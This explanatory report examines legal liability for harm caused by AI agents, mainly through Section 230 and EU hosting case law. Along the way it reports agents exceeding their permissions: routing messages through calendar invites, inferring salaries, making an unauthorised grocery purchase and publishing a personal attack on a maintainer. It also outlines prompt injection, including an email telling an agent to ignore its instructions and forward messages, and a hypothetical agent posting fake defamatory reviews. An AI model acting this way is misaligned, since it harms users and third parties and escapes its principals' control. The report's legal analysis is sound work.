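# Neutral tool or active contributor: who is responsible when AI agents cause harm

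## What an AI agent does and who stands behind it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. People use agents to write programs, answer customers, book travel and handle paperwork. Sometimes that work harms a person who had no part in it, and someone must be held responsible. Courts have long distinguished between those who merely carry or enable what others do and those who help to make it unlawful. A telephone company is not ordinarily liable for a fraud arranged over its lines, but a person who writes the fraudster's script may well be. Agents are hard to place in either group because a user starts one and gives it a goal, much as one would start a machine, but the agent then chooses the steps and often writes the text itself.

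### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Software called the harness turns it into an agent by running the model repeatedly and carrying out what it outputs. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes one cycle of this process. The harness gives the model its current context, such as the user's task and the history of tool calls with their results. The model then produces either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. A tool is a function the model can invoke. Some tools only fetch information (reading an email), and others change something in the world (making a bank transfer). The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context, and starts the cycle again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reduces the loop to three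 steps (plan, act, observe) and counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, and file the expense in the company's system. It follows these steps until the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, which the plan did not cover. Claude might find that it lacks the figure for the cap, ask whether it should get the expense policy from the shared drive, and, if the employee agrees, update the plan and continue. Everything beyond the employee's original request, including the detour, came out of the agent's loop.

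Words like "plan" and "choose" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if a human had produced them, without implying that it has human-like understanding or intent. This distinction matters in a legal discussion, where "intent" is an important term with a technical meaning.

An older chatbot answers once and stops, while an agent can take several steps on its own. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. If a user asks a chatbot to draft an email, nothing goes out until the user chooses to send it. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking before anyone checks its choices. In Yao's terms, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls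 the "how", and the way an agent carries out a task can cause a great deal of harm.

Not every automated process that uses a language model works this way. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model only carries out each step. This matters in practice when something goes wrong, because people can ask the workflow's programmer why one step follows another.

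An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of its task. Each sub-agent has its own context and sometimes its own tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes a common arrangement in which one supervising agent calls specialised agents much as it would call any other tool. Coding products already do this. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that, outside coding, companies rarely connected agents to one another by design.

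Sub-agents add steps between a request and its consequences. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches a set of "ScraperBots", which harvest vast quantities of copyrighted material. The user's request is lawful and does not mention scraping. It is also unsettled what a sub-agent may do on its parent's behalf. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) listed among the unsolved problems which permissions a second agent inherits from the first, and whether it passes the first agent's credentials on to a third.

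### Two ways to go wrong

Some harm comes from agents that work exactly as built. Anthropic describes an agent with no access to email that relays a message anyway by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, deduces what employees earn by combining budget documents, offer letters and public information. Each stays within its permissions and pursues the user's goal in a way the user never meant to allow. The ability to find such workarounds also makes agents useful. The company argues that existing security frameworks cover attackers and deliberate misusers but have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in describing these failures this way, and a lawyer for the injured person might call the same behaviour a design defect.

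Outsiders can also cause harm through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in content that a model processes so that it follows them instead of, or in addition to, the user's request. This works because everything the agent reads arrives in the same context as the user's task, and the model can't reliably tell information from instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one email contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger, which a vulnerable model might do. In this indirect form of the attack, the user never sees the planted text, which may be in a web page, a document or the output of a tool.

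Users can also carry out prompt injection themselves. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how, in December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealership's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for one dollar. A dealership can disown a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent with payment tools could have completed the sale. Developers train models to recognise these attacks, and providers monitor traffic to block them, but Anthropic concedes that even together these safeguards do not guarantee protection.

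### Who controls what

The developer trains the model that the agent runs on. Training shapes what the model can do, what it refuses, and how readily it stops to ask. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a third person in the room with the user and the agent, because the developer's safeguards and system prompt (background instructions included with every request) limit what the agent does for the user.

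The provider runs the service that gives users access to the model or agent. It sees the traffic and can block a request or close an account while the harm is still under way.

The deployer configures the agent, gives it access to systems and puts it to use or offers it to others. IMDA splits what a deployer decides into two parts. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how much freedom the agent has to decide how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The two vary independently. For example, an agent with broad freedom to plan but read-only access to a database cannot change the records if the access control holds.

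The user gives the agent its task and often grants its permissions and approves its steps. An injured third party has no control over any of this. In February 2026, for example, an agent offered a code contribution to a software project, according to the maintainer's own report, which Yao cites. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom, including to blog, and had not read the post before it went out.

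In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. According to Haykel, Fowler had logged the agent into an online grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details, but had never authorised it to buy anything. OpenAI had built safeguards to stop Operator from making such purchases without express permission, but they failed. Fowler and OpenAI both helped make the purchase possible, although neither chose to make it.

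One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes models and the products that run on them, so it is both developer and provider. A business that builds its own agents and puts them to work is also their deployer. Somebody who runs OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a home computer is both deployer and user. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which Anthropic both trained the model and deployed it. The company set Claude to run a vending machine in an office, where it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and finished the month at a loss. Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO". The new version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

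A company's role can also change. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model (which this report calls the developer), the provider of a system that uses the model, and the deployer. Under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a company further down the chain that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk" is from then on treated as its provider, and the original provider generally has to cooperate with it. They also point out that reassigning roles doesn't fix the uneven split of knowledge between companies. The developer knows the model best and the deployer knows the setting best, but some risks appear only when a particular model is used with particular tools in a particular setting. Each can then say, often truthfully, that it lacked information the other had.

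### Liability and immunity

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because software is legally property, not a person. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a claim over what an agent did must therefore be brought against a person or a company, just as a claim over an animal attack is brought against the owner or keeper. In their hypothetical, nobody can sue CreatorBot or the ScraperBots, and every human involved can argue that the agent acted independently. Yao notes that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomous operation alone as a defence, but the statute does not settle which of them should pay or how much.

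A person who is liable for a harm is legally responsible for it and usually has to pay compensation. The grounds for liability differ in what the injured person must prove about the defendant's state of mind or conduct. Intent means that the defendant wanted the result or knew that it was practically certain to follow. Negligence means that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, whatever the defendant wanted. Strict liability requires proof of neither intent nor negligence, so someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was well built.

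Immunity works at an earlier stage. It is a rule that stops a claim before anyone asks whether the defendant did wrong, and lawmakers grant it for reasons of policy. Haykel treats liability and immunity as separate instruments: liability is a stick that deters harm and pays victims, and immunity is a carrot that lawmakers might offer AI companies in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. (A compensation fund that pays victims without looking for fault would be a third possibility.)

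A defendant who loses immunity may still win the case. Suppose a court decides that a website's immunity does not cover a post calling a plumber a thief. The plumber must still prove the elements of defamation, and if the plumber did steal, the claim fails. A defendant who behaved badly may also avoid liability because an immunity applies. People arguing about AI agents often confuse whether a defendant is immune with whether it would otherwise be liable, but the answer to one question is poor evidence about the other.

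### One invented case, four versions

The following case is invented. A small online shop sells coffee grinders, and its rating on a review site has fallen to 3.6 out of five stars. The shop's owner rents an agent from a software company, the provider, which runs it on a model that another company, the developer, trained. The owner connects the agent to a web browser and the shop's email account and gives it a task, which makes the owner both deployer and user.

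Overnight the agent opens a dozen accounts on the review site under made-up names and posts fake customer reviews praising the shop. One review compares the shop with a rival and falsely states that the rival repacks returned grinders and sells them as new. The rival loses customers and wants somebody to compensate it.

The reviews and the damage are the same in all four versions, and nobody ever mentions the rival to the agent. The versions differ in what the agent was given to go on:

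- **A.** The owner tells the agent to write and post fake customer reviews.
- **B.** The owner asks the agent to raise the shop's rating and leaves the method open.
- **C.** The owner asks for a higher rating and expressly forbids fake reviews.
- **D.** The owner makes the same request as in B. While looking for advice on ratings, the agent reads a web page in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to post fake customer reviews, and it follows the instruction.

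The owner, the provider, the developer and, in version D, the stranger who wrote the hidden text are all connected to the false sentence about the grinders. Which of them helped cause the harm, and which only made it possible?

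## Passive conduit, neutral tool and material contributor: the legal tests

The rival in the coffee-grinder case could also try to sue the review site that displayed the false sentence, but in the United States that claim would almost certainly fail. American courts have been working out for thirty years, mostly in cases that predate AI agents, when a service merely displays other people's words and when it helps to make them unlawful.

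### From the telegraph to Section 230

A passive conduit only transmits what others send, without choosing or changing it. The classic example is the telegraph. Judge Paul Matey traced its legal history in a separate opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (Shwartz, 2024), a federal appeals case about a video app. Telegraph companies were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they carried, although a company that knew a message was harmful could be liable. Matey gives the example of an operator who transmits the words "John is a crook." The operator doesn't know whether that is true, so it would be unfair to hold the company liable if it is false.

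Defamation law treated other businesses more strictly. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for repeating a defamatory statement whether or not it knew the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Early online services did not fit either description well. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which did not review what its users posted, to an electronic library. CompuServe won because it had not known about the post in question. Prodigy, which marketed itself to families and deleted messages it found offensive or in bad taste, lost a similar case in 1995. A user had posted on one of Prodigy's message boards accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher.

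The two rulings gave online services a perverse incentive not to moderate. A service that removed some bad posts became responsible for all the others, while a service that removed none was fairly safe. Prodigy received over 60,000 messages a day and told the court that it could not review each one by hand, so under these rulings it would stop deleting posts rather than take responsibility for all of them.

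Congress responded within nine months. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill in 1995 that became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One part protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Courts decide most cases under subsection (c)(1), which bars them from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." *Section 230* (2019), a one-page summary from the digital-rights group EFF, reproduces the subsection.

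*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) protects websites from liability for information provided by "another information content provider." It defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" on the internet. A website is therefore immune for what its users write but not for what it writes itself. Because of the words "in part", a website and its user can both be content providers for the same sentence, so the website isn't immune merely because the user typed it.

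The statute also defines an "access software provider", whose software may filter, choose, analyse, digest, organise or translate content. That list covers much of what an AI agent does with other people's material, but not writing new text. Whether a model's own words count as information from "another" is a separate dispute. TikTok has argued that the list widens the immunity. Matey disagreed, because defining a term does not by itself protect anyone.

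Courts read Section 230 broadly from the start. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster had posted ads on AOL for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained, and sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts. The appeals court held AOL immune for a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. It also held that the immunity covered distributors, so AOL was immune even if it knew about the posts. Matey thinks this was a mistake, because "publisher" and "distributor" were distinct legal terms in 1996 and Congress used only "publisher". But most courts followed *Zeran*, and an American website that ignores a complaint about a user's post generally remains immune.

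### Roommates.com, feature by feature

*Zeran* left open how much a website can do to its users' content before the content becomes partly the website's own. The leading answer comes from Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's 2008 majority opinion in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, decided by an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com, which had about 150,000 active listings, matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. Two fair-housing groups argued that the site was doing online what the law forbids a housing broker to do in person.

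Before using the site, subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and what they wanted in a roommate on the same three points. The company had written both the questions and the menus of permitted answers, so it had no immunity for asking the questions or requiring people to answer. Kozinski compared this to a broker who tells customers to say whether they are Jewish or find another broker.

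The site also lost immunity for displaying the answers on each subscriber's profile page. Subscribers picked the answers, but the company made answering a condition of service and supplied a short list of replies, which made it a developer of the information "at least in part." Roommates.com argued that the user takes the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that a projectionist may push the last button before a film appears on the screen, but this doesn't make the projectionist its sole producer.

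The search and email systems used the same answers to decide who saw which homes. A subscriber who identified as a gay man received no emails about rooms whose owners would not accept gay men, and subscribers with children did not hear about listings that ruled children out. Roommates.com lost immunity for its search too because, unlike an ordinary search engine that filters results, it forced people to disclose these characteristics and then used them to hide housing.

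The court kept the company's immunity for a blank text box headed "Additional Comments," where some subscribers wrote that they preferred white male roommates or were not looking for Black Muslims. The company published these comments as written and gave no guidance on what they should contain. It could not have identified the unlawful ones without reading every comment. The fair-housing groups argued that the earlier questions had encouraged people to discriminate in the box as well. Kozinski considered that encouragement extremely weak and held that courts must resolve close cases in favour of immunity, since websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites."

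The company was therefore immune for the most openly racist content on the site, but not for a bland drop-down menu. Immunity depended on whether the company had helped to supply the allegedly unlawful part, not on how offensive the content was.

Kozinski interpreted "development" of content in the statute as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", rather than merely adding to the content. Under this material contribution test, a website loses immunity "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct." Under the neutral tools test, "providing neutral tools to carry out what may be unlawful or illicit searches" is not development. For example, an ordinary search engine contributes nothing to whatever is unlawful about a user's search for "white roommate."

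An editor's immunity depends on whether the edits contribute to the illegality, not on how many there are. An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message, or shortens it, stays immune because those changes have nothing to do with the libel. But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork" is directly involved in the illegality.

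Kozinski also revisited an earlier case in which a newsletter editor had published an email accusing someone of owning stolen art. The editor was immune if the sender had offered the email for publication, because the editor was then only deciding whether to block it. The editor was not immune if the editor did not believe the sender had offered it, because publishing it was then the editor's own decision. An agent that finds an old private email and posts it raises the same problem, since nobody offered the email for publication.

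Three judges dissented over the profiles and the search. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that sorting, searching and drop-down menus are normal features of interactive websites, and that the majority had confused immunity with liability under housing law. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)* (2008) similarly accused the majority of deciding, without saying so, that housing law should override Section 230. The criticism is fair, because a court can't decide whether a feature contributed to the illegality without some view of what would be illegal, so a test meant to end cases early requires it to consider part of the merits. Roommates.com won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws do not cover people's choice of whom to share a home with, which meant that the conduct for which the company had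 lost its immunity was lawful.

### How later courts moved the line

*FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) involved a website that sold private telephone records. The company passed customers' orders to outside researchers, who obtained the records. Accusearch argued that the information came from others. The Tenth Circuit held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it specifically encourages what is offensive about it. Accusearch had solicited orders for confidential records and paid people to fill them, and the disclosure of those records was the harm. Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result for a simpler reason, which Matey quotes. He wrote that Section 230 protects a service from liability for the content of other people's information, not for the service's own conduct.

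Of the older cases, Accusearch is probably the closest to the work of an AI agent. The customer names a result, and the service sends someone to get it. The important difference is that Accusearch's customers asked for the unlawful thing itself, whereas an agent's user may ask for something harmless that the agent then obtains by an unlawful method.

*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) made it harder to hold websites liable for their users' posts. Anonymous users of a gossip site had posted sexual rumours about Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional cheerleader. The site's operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own comments. A jury awarded Jones $338,000, but the Sixth Circuit overturned the verdict, holding that the operator did not lose immunity by inviting gossip, selecting it and endorsing it afterwards. He would lose it only if he was responsible for what made the posts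 unlawful, and taking a step necessary to display them was not enough. He had no immunity for his own comments, but Jones had not based her claims on them.

*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) applied this thinking to recommendations. Wesley Greer had asked on a social networking site where to find heroin. The site automatically analyzed users' posts to recommend groups to them, and it emailed Greer when another user replied. The heroin Greer bought from that user contained fentanyl, and he died. The Ninth Circuit held the site immune because recommendations and notifications "are not content in and of themselves." The software handled an interest in heroin like any other interest.

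### The split over recommendation algorithms

Dyroff's reasoning became harder to accept as recommendation systems came to select most of what people see. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her "For You Page", a personalised feed that users see without searching. Her mother sued, and in August 2024 the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claims over the recommendation.

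Judge Patty Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous month. The Court said that when a platform compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments, it is engaging in its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz reasoned that if the compilation is TikTok's speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's speech under Section 230, so it is not information from "another." She limited the ruling to recommendations that do not depend on a specific request. If Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's content.

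The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, rejected this approach in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* in July 2025. The case followed the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in which a white teenager killed ten Black people. Survivors and relatives claimed that social media companies had designed addictive products that fed the shooter racist material. Justice Stephen Lindley followed federal decisions that treat the use of an algorithm as editorial work, like choosing a newspaper's front page. If recommending a post made it the platform's own, Lindley wrote, platforms would be liable for every defamatory statement by a user, which Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. And if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. Lindley called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour.

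Lindley's argument about Section 230 is the stronger one. Publishers choose what to publish, so an immunity for publishers would protect them little if they lost it by choosing. Shwartz also did not apply the material contribution test. She established that the recommendation was TikTok's own act, but did not ask whether it added to what made the video harmful. McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, welcomed the result in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) but questioned the court's First Amendment reasoning. Matey's separate opinion offers another basis for the result. According to the complaint, TikTok knew that children had died attempting the challenge and continued to recommend it to children. That would make TikTok liable as a knowing distributor, but only if courts stop following *Zeran*.

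When the Buffalo case reached New York's highest court, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, proposed a compromise in its brief, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Platforms would keep immunity for recommendations unless they materially contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. They could still be liable for harmful design decisions that are separable from publishing.

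On November 23, 2026, that court dismissed the case by four votes to three. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the short unsigned opinion left the Section 230 dismissal in place for Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the plaintiffs had not identified the addictive features of those services. The court dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit on causation, holding that the shooting was not a foreseeable consequence of how the companies designed their platforms. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote that the "traditional editorial functions" test does little to settle whether the activities of modern platforms count as such functions. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected Lindley's view of algorithms.

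A ruling on a California law also challenges the First Amendment half of Lindley's argument. The law requires parental consent before social media companies can show children personalised feeds. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block it and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech. If other courts agree, a platform could lose one of the two protections that Lindley thought it must always have. According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state pursue claims over addictive design.

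Shwartz's distinction between a search and an unrequested recommendation would be awkward to apply to agents. The shop owner in version B asks for a higher rating but doesn't mention fake reviews or the rival.

### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, divides services by their technical function. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, is exempt from liability for what it transmits if it does not initiate the transmission, select the recipient, or select or modify the information. "Caching" is automatic, temporary storage that makes transmission more efficient or secure. To stay exempt, the provider must leave the information unmodified and remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone. "Hosting" is storage at a user's request, as on review sites and social networks. A host is exempt only if it does not know about the illegal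 content, or acts quickly to remove it after finding out.

"Conduit" is a narrower term in EU law than in American cases. Kozinski called a dating site that displayed a fake profile a "passive conduit", but EU law would treat it as a host. Knowledge also matters more in EU law. A European host that ignores a well-founded complaint can lose its exemption, much as an American bookshop could become liable after learning about a libel. The Act avoids Prodigy's dilemma differently, by providing that a service doesn't lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

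A host can also lose the exemption by playing an active role. In *Google France* (2010), Google had sold trademarks as advertising keywords, and people searching for Louis Vuitton were shown adverts for imitations. The Court of Justice held that the exemption depended on whether Google's role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive" and implied no knowledge or control of the stored data. Charging for adverts did not make Google's role active, but helping to write them or select the keywords might. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court held that eBay would play an active role if it helped sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them. Automation alone does not make a host's role active. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations did not show that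 the platform knew about particular illegal videos.

If the provider of the coffee shop's agent claimed to be a host, these cases would be a serious obstacle. The agent drafts the reviews, decides where to post them and promotes the shop, which is close to the help the Court described in *Google France* and *L'Oréal*.

In *Russmedia*, decided on December 2, 2025, the Court limited the hosting exemption through data protection law. An unknown person had posted an advert on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Removing it that quickly would normally be enough for a host to keep the exemption. But the Court held that Russmedia was also a "controller" of the personal data in the advert, meaning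 it helped determine why and how the data was used. Its terms allowed it to copy, distribute and modify adverts for its own commercial purposes.

A marketplace in that position must identify adverts that contain sensitive personal data before it publishes them. It must also check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and it can't use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended a result more favourable to the marketplace. The ruling would not help the coffee-grinder rival much, because a false claim about repacked grinders is not sensitive personal data. The review site would still have to remove the post once it learned that the post was unlawful.

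### Three meanings of "neutral"

Opposing lawyers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a feature is neutral, because "neutral" has at least three meanings.

"Neutral" can mean that a feature is the same for every user. The Roommates.com questionnaire was neutral in this sense, since every subscriber had to answer the same questions. But the questions themselves were the alleged violation, and asking them of everyone did not make the company any less involved in it.

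It can also mean that a feature works the same way whatever the content. The software in *Dyroff* followed the same procedure whether people wrote about heroin or gardening, although it recommended different groups to different users. A feature like this can still cause harm. Snapchat's "Speed Filter" let users show how fast they were moving in a picture or video, whatever else was in it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that the filter had encouraged their sons to drive recklessly. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the claim concerned a feature Snap had made and did not depend on what any user's message contained.

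The third meaning of "neutral" is that a feature contributes nothing to what makes the use unlawful. An editor who removes an obscenity from a libellous message pays attention to content, and may edit one contributor more heavily than another, but adds nothing to the libel. Kozinski's tests use "neutral" in this sense. The European phrase "merely technical, automatic and passive" is closer to indifference to content, so the same editor could be immune in the United States but too active to count as a host in the EU.

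The provider of the coffee shop's agent could truthfully say that all its customers get the same software, and that it would promote a bakery the same way. The rival could accept both points and still object that the software wrote the false sentence about the grinders.

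## Whether text written by a model is the user's or the provider's

The rival's objection, that the software wrote the false sentence, is also the main argument against giving AI companies immunity under Section 230. It has four steps:

1. Section 230 protects a service only for information that another content provider supplied.
2. A language model composes new text, including words that neither the user nor anyone else supplied.
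3. What the model composes counts as the work of the company that runs it.
4. That company is therefore responsible, at least in part, for creating the text, and has no immunity for it.

The first step restates the statute. The second is true of only some outputs. Against the third, one could argue that the chatbot itself might be the other content provider, a possibility that Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* raises. But the statute's definition covers a "person or entity", and the law treats software as property. The fourth step needs qualifying because, under *Roommates.com*, a company loses immunity only if it helped to supply what makes the text unlawful. If a model writes ninety harmless words around a user's libel, the model's provider has not contributed to the libel.

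### Three prompts

If a user types that a named plumber is a thief and tells the model to repeat the sentence, the user has supplied every word, so the second step of the argument fails. The output is like the comments that Roommates.com published as written, and the provider should be immune if the user passes it on.

A request to "summarise these pages" is harder to classify, because every word of the summary may be new even when its claims are not. If an accusation in the summary comes from one of the pages, the model has done what Kozinski's editor did in shortening a libellous message, and the provider has a good claim to immunity. But if the summary drops a "not", or attributes one company's fraud to another company with a similar name, nobody else supplied the falsehood. A court has to compare the summary with the pages to tell these cases apart.

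If a user asks a model to "Write about this person", supplying only a name, and the model invents a criminal conviction, the argument against immunity applies in full. The provider might reply that the model learned everything it produces from other people's writing. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises an article in which Veronica Arias makes a version of this point, that developers train their models but all the content comes from third parties. This would be a fair defence if the provider could point to a page that made the same false claim, but it is a poor one when the model invented the conviction, since people who teach someone a language do not become the authors of what that person later writes.

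Small changes to the third prompt can divide the responsibility. If the user asks for an article saying that a councillor took bribes, and the model adds a date, a sum and a witness, the user has supplied the accusation and the model has supplied the details. Both the user and the provider could be content providers for the same article.

An agent's task usually resembles the third prompt, because the user gives a goal and leaves the content open. Nobody mentions the rival to the coffee shop's agent in any of the four versions, so the sentence about repacked grinders is always new text. On the argument above, the provider has no immunity for that sentence even in version A, where the owner asked for fake reviews.

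The shop's owner might also invoke Section 230, which protects users as well as services, by arguing that the false sentence came from another content provider, the software company. This argument is least convincing in version A, where the owner ordered the deception. Even in versions B and C, a court could answer that people who set a program to post for them are speaking through it.

### The case for immunity and the case against

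Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think it does not protect AI companies for what their models write. Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to creating the content at issue, so when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Wyden agrees, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Their views, given 27 years after the vote, do not bind a court, but they closely follow the statute's words "in whole or in part."

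Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She was answering the policy scholar Matt Perault, who had argued that ChatGPT is a co-creator of its output. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Miers's central premise was that the output depends entirely on the user's query or instructions. The same article quotes a worry that companies would sharply narrow what their products can do if any risky prompt could lead to a long and costly lawsuit.

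The practical worry is reasonable, but the premise does not prove Miers's point. A ghostwritten memoir depends entirely on someone commissioning it, but the ghostwriter still writes it. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, which makes providers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She would like a new immunity designed for AI, and finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it built reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them.

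Others still read the statute as Miers once did. The Regulatory Review also covers an article by Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, who concludes that the statute's language shields AI platforms because their outputs stem from users' prompts. He considers this protection too broad and harmful, and would limit it to companies that take steps to prevent harm.

EFF, a longstanding defender of Section 230, takes a middle position. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (February 2026) argues that a company keeps its immunity when its AI tool simply aggregates information that already exists online, even if the information is defamatory, but has none when the tool fabricates harmful content. Outputs that blend the user's input with the model's fall between the two, and it is hard to determine whether the AI materially contributed to the harm. EFF wants courts to decide these cases individually.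 In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed removing generative AI from Section 230 altogether.

The law professor Eugene Volokh objects to immunity because of its consequences. When a website is immune from liability for a user's post, the victim can in principle sue the user. When a model invents a libel in reply to an innocent question, the user has done nothing wrong and the model cannot be sued. Immunity for the company would therefore, in Volokh's words, "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". This does not prove what the statute means, and under *Zeran* many victims of anonymous posts already have nobody they can find to sue. But the rule Congress wrote moves responsibility from the service to the author, which makes little sense when the service is the only possible author.

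### What American courts have decided

The few American rulings on Section 230 and generative AI mostly concern advertising, not chatbots. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam adverts on Facebook that used his likeness. The federal trial court for northern California refused Meta's request to dismiss the case. It accepted that optimising an advert's appearance to drive engagement could be enough of a contribution for Meta to lose its immunity.

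*Bouck v. Meta*, decided by the same court on March 24, 2026, went further because Meta's software had allegedly written some of the words. Fraudsters had promoted shares in a Chinese company to push up the price before selling their own, finding their victims through Facebook and Instagram adverts for investment groups. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes one advert in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to recommend a private group that shared stock tips. The victims alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional text and images to promote an advertiser's message.

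Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced its text without the fraudsters' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests this could mean that the immunity covers a model that repeats existing material verbatim but not one that outputs something new. That reading seems slightly too broad, because Seeborg relied on the allegation that Meta had generated some of the false statements that drew the victims in. This is the material contribution test again, and new but harmless wording would not meet it.

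On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the adverts, not that its AI had helped to write them. Seeborg treated the algorithms as neutral tools and held Meta immune. The two rulings resemble a controlled experiment, in that the judge, the defendant and the type of fraud stayed the same while the result changed with who had allegedly written the text.

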